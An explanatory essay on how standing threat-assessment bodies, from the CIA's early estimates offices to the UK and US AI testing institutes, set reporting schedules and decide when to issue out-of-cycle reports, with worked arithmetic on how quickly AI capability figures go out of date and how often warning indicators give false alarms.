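# How standing government bodies schedule threat assessments and report significant change, and what this means for frontier AI

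## What standing assessment bodies do

A standing assessment body is a permanent government organisation that assesses a threat or capability for the people who decide how to respond. Most of the well-known ones are intelligence bodies that assess foreign armies, weapons programmes or terrorist groups. Britain and the United States now also run small offices that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because a standing body continues from year to year, it can publish on a fixed schedule and also report outside that schedule when something important changes, whereas a commission of inquiry closes after delivering one report.

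### Collecting information and assessing it

Collectors such as agents, diplomats, satellite operators, radio interceptors and on-site inspectors gather information. Assessors compare all the sources available to them, decide which to believe, and write a judgement that an official can act on.

In 1946 President Truman asked the new Central Intelligence Group, the forerunner of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), for a daily digest of the many cables and reports he received. James Byrnes, his secretary of state, thought that informing the president about foreign affairs was his job, and the two men agreed that the digest would contain only factual statements. Kuhns (2022), in a history of the CIA's first analytical office, thinks the early issues probably did little but confuse the president. An alarming report of Soviet troop movements might appear one day and a contradictory report from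 another source the next, with no comment on which to believe. Analysts started adding comments in December 1946.

Assessors also differ in what they judge. A capability is what someone or some system can do, while an intention is what a government or group means to do. Definitions vary between agencies, but they usually speak of a threat when an actor has both the capability and the intention to do harm. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is, given the defences against it, and how bad it would be.

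Capabilities tend to leave more evidence than intentions. Tanks need roads and depots, but a decision to use them may be known to only a few people and change within a day. For example, Kuhns recounts that in 1950, less than a week before North Korea invaded the South, CIA analysts judged the North Korean army capable of taking Seoul. They also wrote repeatedly that year that China could send enough troops to change the course of the war. They were right about both capabilities, but they did not expect the invasion, nor did they expect the Chinese intervention until it was well under way.

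US intelligence estimates generally cover foreign developments and do not compare American forces with foreign ones, according to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The lack of such a comparison misled several senators in late 1990. Intelligence assessments (not formal estimates, in this case) predicted that a war against Iraq would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and the senators voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground fighting was over in days. A former committee staff member complained afterwards that nobody had given the committee an assessment of US forces against Iraqi ones, or told it that stealth aircraft would take part.

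### Daily reporting, estimates and warnings

Daily reporting keeps officials up to date. In a January 1948 directive, the US National Security Council called this reporting "current intelligence" and defined it as information of immediate interest that officials usually use "without the delays incident to complete evaluation or interpretation". The CIA's daily schedule explains the wording. Couriers brought the cables at 9 a.m., analysts had about an hour to draft, and by 1 p.m. the finished summary was on its way to about 15 recipients.

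An estimate is a written judgement about something nobody can fully know, such as a capability that a government hides, an intention, or a future event. One practitioner, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes estimates as "considered judgments as to the likely course of events" and denies that they are predictions. In the US system, analysts from several agencies draft an estimate and all the agencies review it. This normally takes several months and can take more than a year, according to *National Intelligence Estimates*, a 2009 memo from Harvard's Belfer Center.

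A warning is a notice that a particular harm is coming closer, given early enough for its reader to act. To give warnings, analysts need indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that a threat is growing or an event is near. Someone also has to keep watching for these signs. In July 1950, after the invasion of South Korea, US intelligence started sending the White House a weekly Situation Summary to warn of communist attacks elsewhere.

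For assessment bodies, false alarms matter as much as missed attacks. In March 1948 General Lucius Clay, the US military governor in Germany, cabled Washington that war might come with "dramatic suddenness". His evidence was a change in Soviet attitude that he said he could not define. CIA analysts responded in the daily summary that they did not believe the Soviet Union was ready to risk war in Europe. They held to that view, which proved correct, through the Berlin blockade.

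### The Korean surprise and the Office of National Estimates

The United States had a permanent analytical office for several years before it had a working system of estimates. Truman created the Central Intelligence Group in January 1946 so that one organisation would put together everything the government knew about a danger and prevent another surprise like the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Its analysts became the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which grew from 60 employees in June 1946 to 709 by the end of 1950.

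ORE's duties included writing estimates, but it had no schedule for them, and it put the president's daily summary first because he liked it. According to an internal memo that Kuhns quotes, ORE could work on estimates only "after current intelligence requirements are met", and many developments that merited an estimate had not received one. The drafter of the first estimate, on Soviet policy, had three days to research it, write it and clear it with the other agencies. The rest of the government did not treat the estimates as authoritative. Ray Cline, who worked on the early ones, remembered officials taking their own agencies' views to the White House to argue their case.

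Korea was one of the subjects that suffered. In February 1949 ORE judged a northern invasion highly probable if US troops left the South. Army intelligence dissented, calling it only possible. The last 8,000 troops left that June. ORE's next estimate devoted to Korea came out on 19 June 1950, almost sixteen months after the previous one, and used information up to 15 May. According to CIA's *Baptism by Fire*, a collection of histories and documents on the agency's part in the war, the drafters noted that tanks and heavy artillery were massing along the 38th parallel, the border between the two Koreas, and that civilians were being evacuated from the area. But they found that the situation had not changed significantly and did not see war as imminent. North Korea invaded six days after the estimate came out.

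Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, insisted that the agency had reported invasion preparations as late as 20 June. Months later, the newspaper columnist Peter Edson wrote that Washington was still arguing over whether intelligence or the military command had failed. Before the argument was settled, Truman replaced Hillenkoetter with General Walter Bedell Smith, who took office in October 1950. According to the CIA, Smith's priorities included the "consistent, systematic production of estimates".

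Smith broke up ORE and gave the job of writing estimates to a new Office of National Estimates under William Langer, a Harvard historian who had run the main US analytical staff during the Second World War. Smith had imagined an organisation of 1,000 people, but Langer persuaded him to settle for a group of senior officers that would never exceed 50. CIA's *Organization and Functions* (1950), the regulation that set out the office's work, lists two functions, estimative (writing the judgement) and coordinative (bringing the agencies to an agreed text).

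The Korean War's role in causing the reform is less certain than the usual account suggests. In January 1949, well over a year before the invasion, three intelligence veterans who had reviewed the CIA for the National Security Council recommended replacing ORE with a small estimates group. The war gave a new director the authority to do it. The new group was permanent, as ORE had been, but it was small and its main work was estimates, so its staff were less likely to set them aside to deal with the morning's cables.

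### The bodies that recur

The Office of National Estimates lasted until 1973, when the CIA replaced it with National Intelligence Officers, each responsible for a region or a subject. In 1979 those officers became the National Intelligence Council, which now works under the Director of National Intelligence and produces National Intelligence Estimates, the most formal judgements of the US intelligence agencies. By July 2026 the council had lost about 20 staff, including senior officers for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

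Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee dates from 1936. It brings the heads of the intelligence agencies together with senior officials from policy departments such as the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. A full-time assessment staff in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, drafts the papers that the committee discusses and agrees on.

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre has a much narrower subject. Britain set it up in 2003 and housed it with MI5, the domestic security service. Analysts on loan from the agencies, the police and government departments work there, and the centre sets the national terrorism threat level.

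The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is an international body rather than part of any one government. Its inspectors check that states account for their nuclear material and do not divert it to weapons. They depend on the cooperation of the states they inspect, much as AI testers depend on the companies whose models they test.

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its researchers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and examine how well the models' safeguards hold up.

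Its US counterpart has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits a presidential order that agencies should write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware described in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The centre is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its task is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may endanger national security, and to assess both American and foreign systems. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026),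 put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

CAISSI also has the weakest claim of the group to be a standing body. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Without such a law, an administration can rename, move or close the centre largely as it likes.

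### Scheduled reports and ad hoc reports

The standing bodies covered here issue two kinds of report. Recurring assessments come out at a fixed interval, called the cadence, whether or not anything has happened. Ad hoc reports come out in response to a trigger, which can be a request, an event or a crossed threshold.

A body that wrote only ad hoc reports would depend on somebody noticing that a report was needed. ORE worked more or less like this, writing estimates "as the occasion arises", and it went almost sixteen months without writing one on Korea. An annual estimate would have been due in February 1950. It might well have been wrong, since a month earlier ORE had read the southward movement of North Korean troops as probably defensive. But the Americans had withdrawn by then, and the drafters would have had to compare that reading with their own forecast from the year before that an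 invasion would follow an American withdrawal.

A body that reported only on a fixed schedule could report a significant change too late. Every report has a lag between its last information and its delivery, and it becomes more outdated until the next edition. Even a lag of days can be too long. An estimate of 24 November 1950 on Chinese intervention in Korea used information up to 15 November, and its drafters could not say whether China was committed to a full-scale offensive. As many as 300,000 Chinese troops attacked the next day. No reporting schedule would have solved this problem, which requires staff who monitor new information continuously. The Office of National Estimates had formed a current intelligence staff on 15 November, with a 24-hour watch and a procedure for urgent information. Within two months that staff had become part of a separate office.

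The two tracks also depend on each other for their content. An ad hoc report is supposed to announce a significant change, meaning one large enough to alter a judgement in the last report or a decision based on it. This requires a last report that is recent and definite enough to compare against. In June 1950, ORE knew of tanks on the border and evacuated villages but still classed them as no significant change. A scheduled report can list in advance the observations that would overturn its conclusions. The people on watch then know what to look for, and the drafters of the next edition can take their time because others can also raise the alarm.

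When agencies have no baseline assessment, their urgent report must also provide one. *National Intelligence Estimates*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, says that US intelligence agencies had no estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes ready when President Bush asked Congress for authority to use force against Iraq in September 2002. They wrote one in under a month and wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Haste contributed to the error, but the agencies had also had no human sources in Iraq reporting on the weapons since inspectors left in 1998.

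More frequent reporting will not correct a judgement that analysts have stopped questioning. On 3 October 1950 the CIA told its readers that China would not consider open intervention in Korea to be in its interest. Kuhns counts eight later daily summaries in which the analysts repeated their doubts, first that China would intervene at all and then that the intervention would become a large-scale attack. The last appeared on 17 November, three weeks after Chinese troops entered combat.

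## Setting the calendar for recurring assessments

A legislature can write the date of a recurring assessment into law, or a government can tie the assessment to its budget or planning cycle. Some assessment bodies choose their own dates. The choice affects who notices if a report is late, and how easily the schedule can change when a threat starts to grow faster.

### A date fixed by law

Every year, the US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, which describes the main threats to the country for Congress and the public. The law now requires it, but *The Trump Administration Is Stalling an Intel Report* (Walcott, 2020) reports that Directors of National Intelligence had presented such an assessment since 2006 without any legal duty to do so.

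The custom failed in 2020. That January, intelligence officials and congressional staff were still discussing whether to hold the usual public hearing. One supporter of the hearing told CNN (2020) that he understood why the agencies wanted to avoid a confrontation with a president who had undercut their testimony the year before. The House Intelligence Committee expected the report on 12 February, but the administration postponed it without explanation. Two officials who had read a final draft told Walcott that it warned the United States remained unprepared for a global pandemic. His article appeared on 9 March 2020, when covid-19 was already spreading. The next public edition of the report came out in April 2021.

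Congress made the custom a legal duty in December 2020. Under 50 U.S.C. 3043b, the director must submit a report on worldwide threats by the first Monday in February each year. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex only where the agencies need one to protect their sources and methods. The director must also testify about the report in open session if the intelligence or armed services committees ask. These requirements address most of what went wrong in 2020, when the draft stayed classified and the hearing did not take place.

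The strategy section that precedes it has a weaker deadline. The director must develop a national intelligence strategy every four years and report on it to Congress within 45 days of completing it. Those 45 days start only when the strategy is complete, so the director can finish it late without missing the reporting deadline.

People often defend fixed dates on the ground that nobody can quietly drop a report that is due. The record since 2020 supports this, although the reports have not always been punctual. The first report under the new law was due on 1 February 2021, twelve days into a new administration, but it used information up to 9 April, so it was more than two months late. The 2024 report used information up to 22 January (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2024) and is dated 5 February, the last day the law allowed (beSpacific, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence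 (ODNI, 2024) did not release it to the public until 11 March.

In 2026 the deadline was 2 February, but the report came out on 18 March, more than six weeks late (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). It used information up to 14 March, so it cannot have been finished by the deadline (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026).

The section sets no penalty for lateness. Still, an assessment has come out every year since the law passed, and anyone can check how late each one was. At the Senate hearing in March 2026, Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, said that she was giving the briefing under her office's "statutory responsibility". In 2020 the administration could skip the assessment by leaving a hearing unscheduled, but to drop the 2026 report it would have had to break a law in front of four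 committees.

A fixed date does much less to ensure that each assessment covers a particular subject. The law requires an assessment of worldwide threats but does not list them. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared the 2026 edition with the previous two and found that AI had become far more prominent, both as a weapon of war and as a field of competition with China. But it found no meaningful mention of AI's use in disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length at the 2024 hearing. Readers cannot tell whether the agencies thought this threat had shrunk or preferred not to write about it. A law could address this by naming subjects that the agencies must cover, or by requiring them to explain why they dropped one.

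### Dates that follow a budget or a plan

The Office of National Estimates wrote yearly estimates of Soviet military power, including the strategic forces that could attack the United States. No law set their date, but everyone involved knew that they had to be ready in November or December for the US budget cycle. The estimates therefore reached officials just before they decided how much to spend.

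The rest of the office's programme was much less stable. In autumn 1950 Bedell Smith and the heads of the other intelligence agencies approved a list of 11 estimates, which grew to 20 during November. Emergencies repeatedly upset the plan for 1951. In early 1953 the agency heads decided to plan firmly for only one quarter and tentatively for the next three. Later that year they returned to a firm twelve-month schedule, and in 1956 they switched to planning two quarters ahead, except for the annual Soviet military estimates, which kept their place at the end of the year.

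A calendar tied to a planning process can be disrupted when that process changes. Under President Eisenhower, the National Security Council's staff planned policy papers well in advance, and the office generally wrote an estimate to accompany each one. After President Kennedy dismantled this planning system, the council asked for considerably fewer estimates, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and Bundy's staff still gave the office guidance on what to cover.

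Firm deadlines can also leave little or no time for review. A committee of atomic energy specialists drafted the yearly estimate of the Soviet nuclear programme in language that few officials could follow. In 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, ordered the committee to send its draft to the Board of National Estimates, the senior officers who supervised the estimates, so that they could improve the summary. The committee's chairman refused and met the deadline without the board's review. The next year he sent the draft, but too late for the board to do more than read it.

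The European Union schedules its assessment of organised crime to fit the policy cycle of a joint programme called EMPACT. Europol, the EU's police agency, produces the Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment every four years. Ministers use it to choose priorities, national police forces and EU agencies carry out action plans, and an independent evaluation closes the cycle. The 2025 assessment identified seven key threats for the 2026 to 2029 cycle, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the enhancement of EMPACT and on EU crime priorities* (2025).

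Because four years is a long time to rely on one description of criminal networks, the ministers also asked Europol for an interim report on "new, changing or emerging threats", though they set no date for it. They told Europol to take account of the priorities already agreed, so the report will probably influence the action plans more than the priorities. Each plan now covers two years, whereas PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Fight against organised crime* described annual plans for the previous cycle. This gives police forces more time to carry out a plan, and Europol can still warn them of a new threat before the cycle ends.

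### Revising without a fixed date

Britain has moved towards revising its main risk assessment continuously. The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's internal judgement of the most serious emergencies that could affect the country, from pandemics to cyberattacks, and the National Risk Register is its public version. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, noted that a 2023 review of foreign and security policy had put the internal assessment under "rolling, iterative review", and asked how the public register would keep up. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) states that by January 2025 the internal assessment was "a dynamic assessment process", with officials reassessing risks more regularly.

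In practice, officials still make revisions in rounds. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) described one round early that year and another that began in June. During each round, panels of outside experts challenge the departments' assumptions. Revisions have therefore become more frequent and partial, but not continuous.

The public register still appears at irregular intervals. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2020) covered the next two years, but the next edition came out in 2023, after that period had ended. When the government published the January 2025 edition, a minister promised another "as needed", according to the parliamentary record on Parallel Parliament (2025), and it came 18 months later. In March 2026, when the public edition was 14 months old, the security minister, Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, told Parliament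 that the government kept both documents "under continual review". The register had no due date, so nobody could call it late. The government makes an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience, which gives MPs a regular occasion to ask about the register.

Another drawback of rolling revision is the extra record-keeping. When officials revise entries at different times, readers need to know the date of each one, and somebody has to keep the old versions so that analysts can still recognise a significant change.

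The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials judge how likely malicious acts are within two years, and other risks within five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The same reasoning would support updating the assessments of malicious risks more often than those of floods or heatwaves.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

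The UK AI Security Institute began running evaluations in November 2023. Its first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covered models released up to October 2025. One of the report's measures was the length of cyber tasks, such as finding a weakness in software, that a model can complete unaided half the time, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. That length had doubled roughly every eight months, which the Institute called an upper bound on the doubling time. In February 2026 the Institute put the doubling time at 4.7 months.

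Such growth makes it possible to calculate the cost of delay. Suppose that a report gives the latest measured value, Q, and makes no projection. If the quantity doubles every d months, its true value t months after the measurement is Q × 2^(t/d). The report reaches its readers after a lag of L months, and they rely on it for another T months, the cadence, until the next edition arrives. At that point the measurement is L + T months old, and the report understates the present by a factor of

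2^((L + T)/d)

With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the figure in a yearly report with a three-month lag is too low by a factor of 2^(15/4.7), or about 9, by the time the next report comes out. For a quarterly report with a one-month lag, the factor is 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8.

The table applies the formula to these two schedules and to three of the real ones. The real reports do not contain the Institute's measure, so the figures for them show how out of date the measure would become if they did.

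| Schedule | Age of the figure just before the next edition | Factor if it doubles every 8 months | Factor if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one-month lag | 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Annual Threat Assessment, 2026 edition, if the next is on time | 10.6 months | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Yearly, three-month lag | 15 months | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| UK National Risk Register, January 2025 edition, ignoring lag | 18 months | 4.8 | 14 |
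| Europol's four-year assessment, ignoring lag | 48 months | 64 | about 1,200 |

To keep the error below a factor of two, the reporting lag and the interval between reports must add up to less than one doubling time. If the doubling time is 4.7 months, a body with a one-month lag would have to report more often than every 3.7 months. Most older subjects of threat assessment change far more slowly. If a missile force doubled every five years, a figure 15 months old would be too low by only a factor of 1.19. A yearly schedule that is adequate for missiles can therefore leave estimates of AI badly out of date.

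Lag and the interval between editions add equally to a figure's age just before the next edition, but the figure's average age while in use is L + T/2. Cutting a month from the lag therefore reduces the average age twice as much as cutting a month from the interval, and it requires no extra editions. The Annual Threat Assessment has little to gain from a shorter lag, because the 2026 edition was released only four days after the latest information in it. Almost all of that edition's ageing will come from the wait for the next one.

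The formula assumes smooth growth, but AI capabilities can jump when a company releases a new model. A quarterly report might come out a week before such a release and be wrong for most of the quarter. Task length is also only one part of a threat. A model that can complete tasks nine times as long will not necessarily cause nine times as much harm, because harm also depends on who can use the model and how good the defences are.

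### What a projection can repair

A report can reduce the error that builds up as a figure ages by including the growth rate and instructions for updating the figure. If the trend continues and the doubling time is right, updating removes this error, however old the report is.

Suppose that a report assumes a doubling time of eight months and the true figure is 4.7, both taken from the Institute's own estimates. After 15 months, readers who use the projection will multiply the old value by 3.7 when they should multiply it by 9.1, so their result will be too low by a factor of about 2.5. This error is much smaller than the factor of 9 they would face if they used the old value unchanged, but it is larger than the error from a quarterly report with no projection. Frequent editions also give a body more chances to discover that its doubling time is wrong.

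A projection cannot reveal a capability that nobody has measured, or predict that growth will suddenly speed up or stall. It also does not cover safeguards, which may improve or fail on a different timetable. Assessment bodies may not want to make projections either. The Institute warned that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", so officials who extrapolate its trends must take responsibility for the result themselves.

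### The case against short cycles

The formula counts only the age of a figure and leaves out the cost of producing each new edition, so by that formula the best interval between editions would always be the shortest possible one.

Recurring assessments take a lot of staff time. The Office of National Estimates found that the system could handle about 50 full estimates a year. In some crisis years it produced more than 70, but many of these were short papers rushed through under emergency procedures. The drafters could sometimes work faster, but the agency heads who had to approve the texts could not find the time. At planning meetings, the office's chairman spent much of his effort turning down proposals for new estimates. A US national estimate normally takes several months, so drafters on a quarterly schedule would often have to start the next edition before finishing the current one.

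Drafters in a hurry are also likely to keep the old text and change a few numbers. People tend to stay close to an earlier judgement anyway, as the CIA's analysts did over Chinese intervention in Korea, and a short deadline leaves them less time to question it. Examining the assumptions behind an assessment needs time set aside from routine updates. The British government, for example, planned a review of its risk assessment method for late 2025, in addition to its regular updates.

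Readers may also stop paying attention to repeated warnings. Walcott noted that the 2019 threat assessment was the third in three years to warn that a new strain of influenza could cause a pandemic and that the country was unprepared. During those years the administration dismissed the National Security Council's global health staff and cut money for pandemic preparedness. Officials may have read the warnings and had other priorities, so this doesn't prove that repetition made them stop paying attention. But it gives little reason to think they would have acted if the warnings had come every quarter instead of every year.

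These objections apply mainly to full written judgements, which several agencies have to debate and approve. Measurements take less work to repeat once a body has built the tests, and nuclear inspectors already issue quarterly reports on some countries. An AI assessment body could publish new test results every quarter and rewrite its overall judgement once a year, as long as it gave the date of each result.

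## Triggers for reports outside the calendar

A government body may issue an extra report between scheduled editions because a decision-maker requests one, an observation crosses a threshold that officials set in advance, or the assessors conclude on their own that their last judgement no longer holds.

Most standing bodies use a mix of these triggers because each has a weakness. Officials request a report only when they already suspect something. Thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has imagined. Assessors who rely on their own judgement have to find fault with their own work.

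### Requests and special estimates

When an American official needs a formal judgement that is not on the schedule, the intelligence agencies can write a Special National Intelligence Estimate, usually on a narrow question and often for few readers. The Office of National Estimates finished its first special estimate in January 1951, on the international implications of holding a beachhead in South Korea, and had written 54 by the end of 1953. Later ones covered security in a country the president was about to visit, for example, or how other governments would respond to an action the United States was considering. The office made policy officials specify the action because its staff did not want to propose policy.

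In a crisis, the agencies could produce an estimate within hours instead of the usual six to eight weeks. On 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the Soviet premier sent threatening notes to Britain and France. The CIA's acting director called the agency heads to a meeting at 9:30 that evening. The office received the official translation of the notes at about 9, one officer drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in half an hour, and the agency heads approved it around midnight.

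A report written on request has at least one interested reader, and the request can raise questions the assessors would not have thought of. But a request can also come too late for careful work. In 2002, senators requested an estimate of Iraq's weapons about a month before they voted on the war, and the estimate was hurried.

### Changing a judgement already in force

Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre can change the national threat level at any time, without a request. The level has no expiry date and is set on a five-point scale from low to critical. "Severe" means that an attack is highly likely, and "critical" means that one is highly likely in the near future. After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, the centre raised the level from severe to critical the next day and lowered it again four days later. The European Union's scientific panel on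 AI is similarly free to send regulators an alert about a model.

The centre can act this quickly partly because it is changing only one word, and nobody has to agree on a long text. But readers cannot learn from one word where an attack might happen or what form it might take, and they cannot see changes in the danger that are too small to move the level.

The US agencies could change a written estimate by sending a memorandum to its holders, the officials who had received copies. Such a memorandum amends particular judgements and leaves the rest in force, so there is less to write and approve. The agencies could also issue a new estimate that relied on an old one for background, as they did in August 1962, when a CIA estimate on Cuba updated one from March.

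### The Cuban estimate of September 1962

The August estimate described Cuba's military capabilities as essentially defensive and called it unlikely that the Soviet bloc would equip Cuba for major independent military operations. Reports then began to show a steep rise in Soviet arms deliveries, and the agencies started work on a special estimate. One of the two Latin America analysts at the Office of National Estimates, Absher, had finished his CIA training that June. He later wrote a study of the crisis.

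The agency heads approved the special estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), on 19 September. It concluded that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. It also said the Soviets might be tempted to add more "offensive" weapons, such as light bombers, submarines and further types of short-range missile, depending heavily on whether they believed they could do so without provoking an American military reaction.

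The drafters also considered medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could reach much of the United States from Cuba. They wrote that such missiles would give the Soviet Union a considerable military advantage, but that deploying them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". They thought a submarine base was more likely.

John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) reports that on 10 August he had told a group of the National Security Council that the Soviets would take the risk of putting offensive missiles in Cuba. He was in France on his honeymoon while the agencies finished the estimate, and kept in touch with his headquarters by cable. One cable, *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, said the draft discussed medium-range missiles in detail and judged them unlikely without a radical change in Soviet policy.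 It also said senior officials knew that developments in Cuba might escape detection once the new Soviet anti-aircraft missiles there were working.

Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates from 1952 to 1967, defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), an article for the CIA's journal. He admitted that he and his colleagues "came down on the wrong side". He explained that they had no direct evidence of missiles, so they reasoned from the Soviets' caution in earlier crises and Americans' anger about Castro. They assumed that Soviet leaders knew about this anger and would not risk deploying missiles.

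Observers in Cuba supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months up to 14 October. The CIA's inspector general later picked out eight that could be related to offensive missiles. Kent thought two or three of them should have made the estimators stop and think, but none of these had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that reports from the ground were wrong. Some time before 14 October, the office received a photograph of a Soviet ship heading for Cuba with crated Il-28 light bombers on its deck, but it still did not amend the estimate.

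On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites, and analysts identified them the next day. The agencies issued new special estimates on 19 and 20 October. By then the government knew the missiles were there, so the drafters assessed how the Soviet Union would react to American responses such as a blockade or an invasion. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October.

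### Why Kent did not reopen the estimate

The senior members of Kent's office began each working day by reviewing new information that might require them to revise an estimate. They reopened one only if its subject was still of considerable importance and firm new evidence pointed to a significant departure from the earlier judgement. They would not normally reopen an estimate to change "probably" to "almost certainly", or to adjust a quantity by a few percentage points. Kent thought a looser rule would have forced them to reopen finished estimates almost every day.

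He argued that the evidence before 14 October was too weak to meet this standard. At most, it would have justified softening the judgement on missiles and adding a sentence or two about the new uncertainty. Officials had also already received the new reports from the current intelligence staff, who sent out about ten thousand items a year. A memorandum to holders in early October would have given the office "a better record on paper", but he doubted that it would have moved the government to urgent action.

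Kent probably undervalued the memorandum. The estimate was the agreed view of all the agencies, so officials who read a report of missiles in early October had good reason to dismiss it. With a short amendment, they would at least have known that the agencies were less sure than before.

The photograph of the crated bombers also deserved more attention. The drafters had written that the Soviets would send light bombers only if they thought they could avoid an American military reaction. The crates suggested that the Soviets were less worried about a reaction than the drafters had assumed. This did not prove that missiles would follow, but the judgement on missiles rested on the same assumption.

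Smith also criticizes this assumption. He accepts that the drafters asked the right question and tried to see it from Moscow's side, but he finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone tested their belief about what the Soviet leaders understood. Khrushchev expected the missiles, once operational, to deter the United States from acting, and the drafters apparently did not consider this. Smith adds that since at least the mid-1990s officials have increasingly asked analysts to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. Kent thought that offering a planner several possibilities was of little use.

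In February 1963 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rated the agencies' work poorly for the period before 14 October and highly for the period after. Opinion on McCone is more divided. Smith cites a scholarly study that found no general lesson in McCone's correct prediction, and memoirs by participants who thought McCone had not argued his case convincingly.

McCone's disagreement could still have been a reason to re-examine the question. But *The Law and Custom of the National Intelligence Estimate* (Kent, 1976) explains that a national estimate was formally the director's own. McCone's doubts therefore could not appear in it as a dissent. A rule that a senior official's serious disagreement starts a review would have given his view some effect without requiring anyone to accept it.

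### Indicator lists

Assessors can settle part of this decision in advance by listing indicators. Cynthia Grabo, who worked on US warning staffs from the Korean War until the 1970s, explained the method in *Anticipating Surprise*, a handbook for analysts first made public in 2002. In her terms, an indicator is a step an adversary would be expected to take before an attack, and an indication is evidence that the adversary is taking that step. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists in a particular town have left for their barracks is an indication.

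Grabo describes three ways to find indicators. Analysts can work out what any army has to do before it fights, study the doctrine of the country concerned, and look at how that country behaved in recent wars and crises. Someone then compares incoming reports with the list of indicators.

She did not want analysts to treat the list as a scorecard. An army may skip some steps, collectors will miss others, and troops preparing for an exercise may do much the same things as troops preparing for an attack. Analysts still have to judge what a set of indications means, but with a list they have to explain why they set any indication aside. In June 1950, a list could have obliged ORE's drafters to explain why massed tanks and evacuated villages on the Korean border did not amount to a significant change.

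Indicators based on past behaviour are least useful when an adversary does something new. The Cuban estimate also had this weakness, because it relied on Soviet precedent. A better list of indicators for Cuba would have started from the missiles' physical features and requirements, such as their length, the vehicles that moved them and the kind of site they launched from.

### How often a signal is false

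Even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any month. An indicator gives a signal in 90 per cent of the months when the event is coming, and it misfires in 5 per cent of quiet months. The probability that a signal is real is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067, or about 27 per cent.

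Over 1,000 months, for example, the event occurs in 20, and the indicator signals it in 18 of those. The indicator also gives a false signal in 5 per cent of the other 980 months, which is 49 months. The assessors therefore receive 67 signals, of which 49 are false.

The indicator is still useful, because a signal raises the probability of the event from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, and a month without a signal lowers it to about 0.2 per cent. But a body that issued an urgent report after every signal would do so about once every 15 months and be wrong nearly three times out of four. Kent warned that readers who heard "wolf" too often would stop listening, or be frightened into a drastically wrong policy.

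Longer lists of indicators produce more false alarms. If each of ten indicators misfires independently in 5 per cent of quiet months, at least one will misfire in about 40 per cent of them. If assessors wait until two indicators fire in the same month, false alarms fall to about 9 per cent of quiet months. Real indicators are rarely independent, however, since a single military exercise can set off several at once.

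One solution is a two-step trigger. A signal automatically starts a short review, and the assessors issue a report only if the review supports the signal. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 per cent of the real signals and wrongly confirm 10 per cent of the false ones. The table shows what would happen over the same 1,000 months.

| | Event coming | Quiet | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 20 | 980 | 2% |
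| Months with a signal | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Months with a report after review | 16.2 | 4.9 | 77% |

The assessors would now issue about 21 reports instead of 67, and roughly three in four would be right. However, the review would make the system miss 3.8 events in 20 instead of 2. To match that accuracy without the review, while still catching 90 per cent of events, the indicator would have to give false alarms in only about 0.6 per cent of quiet months.

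These figures assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the indicator's. If the reviewers only reread the report that set off the signal, they will probably repeat its error. They need new evidence, such as a fresh photograph or a second source, and the authority to ask for it.

Reviews also have to finish in time. The flight that found the missiles came only 25 days after the approval of the Cuban estimate. A review of a few days could have fitted into that period, but a new estimate at the usual pace could not. If the reviewers find no change, they should record that finding with a date, so that nobody mistakes a second weak signal for the first.

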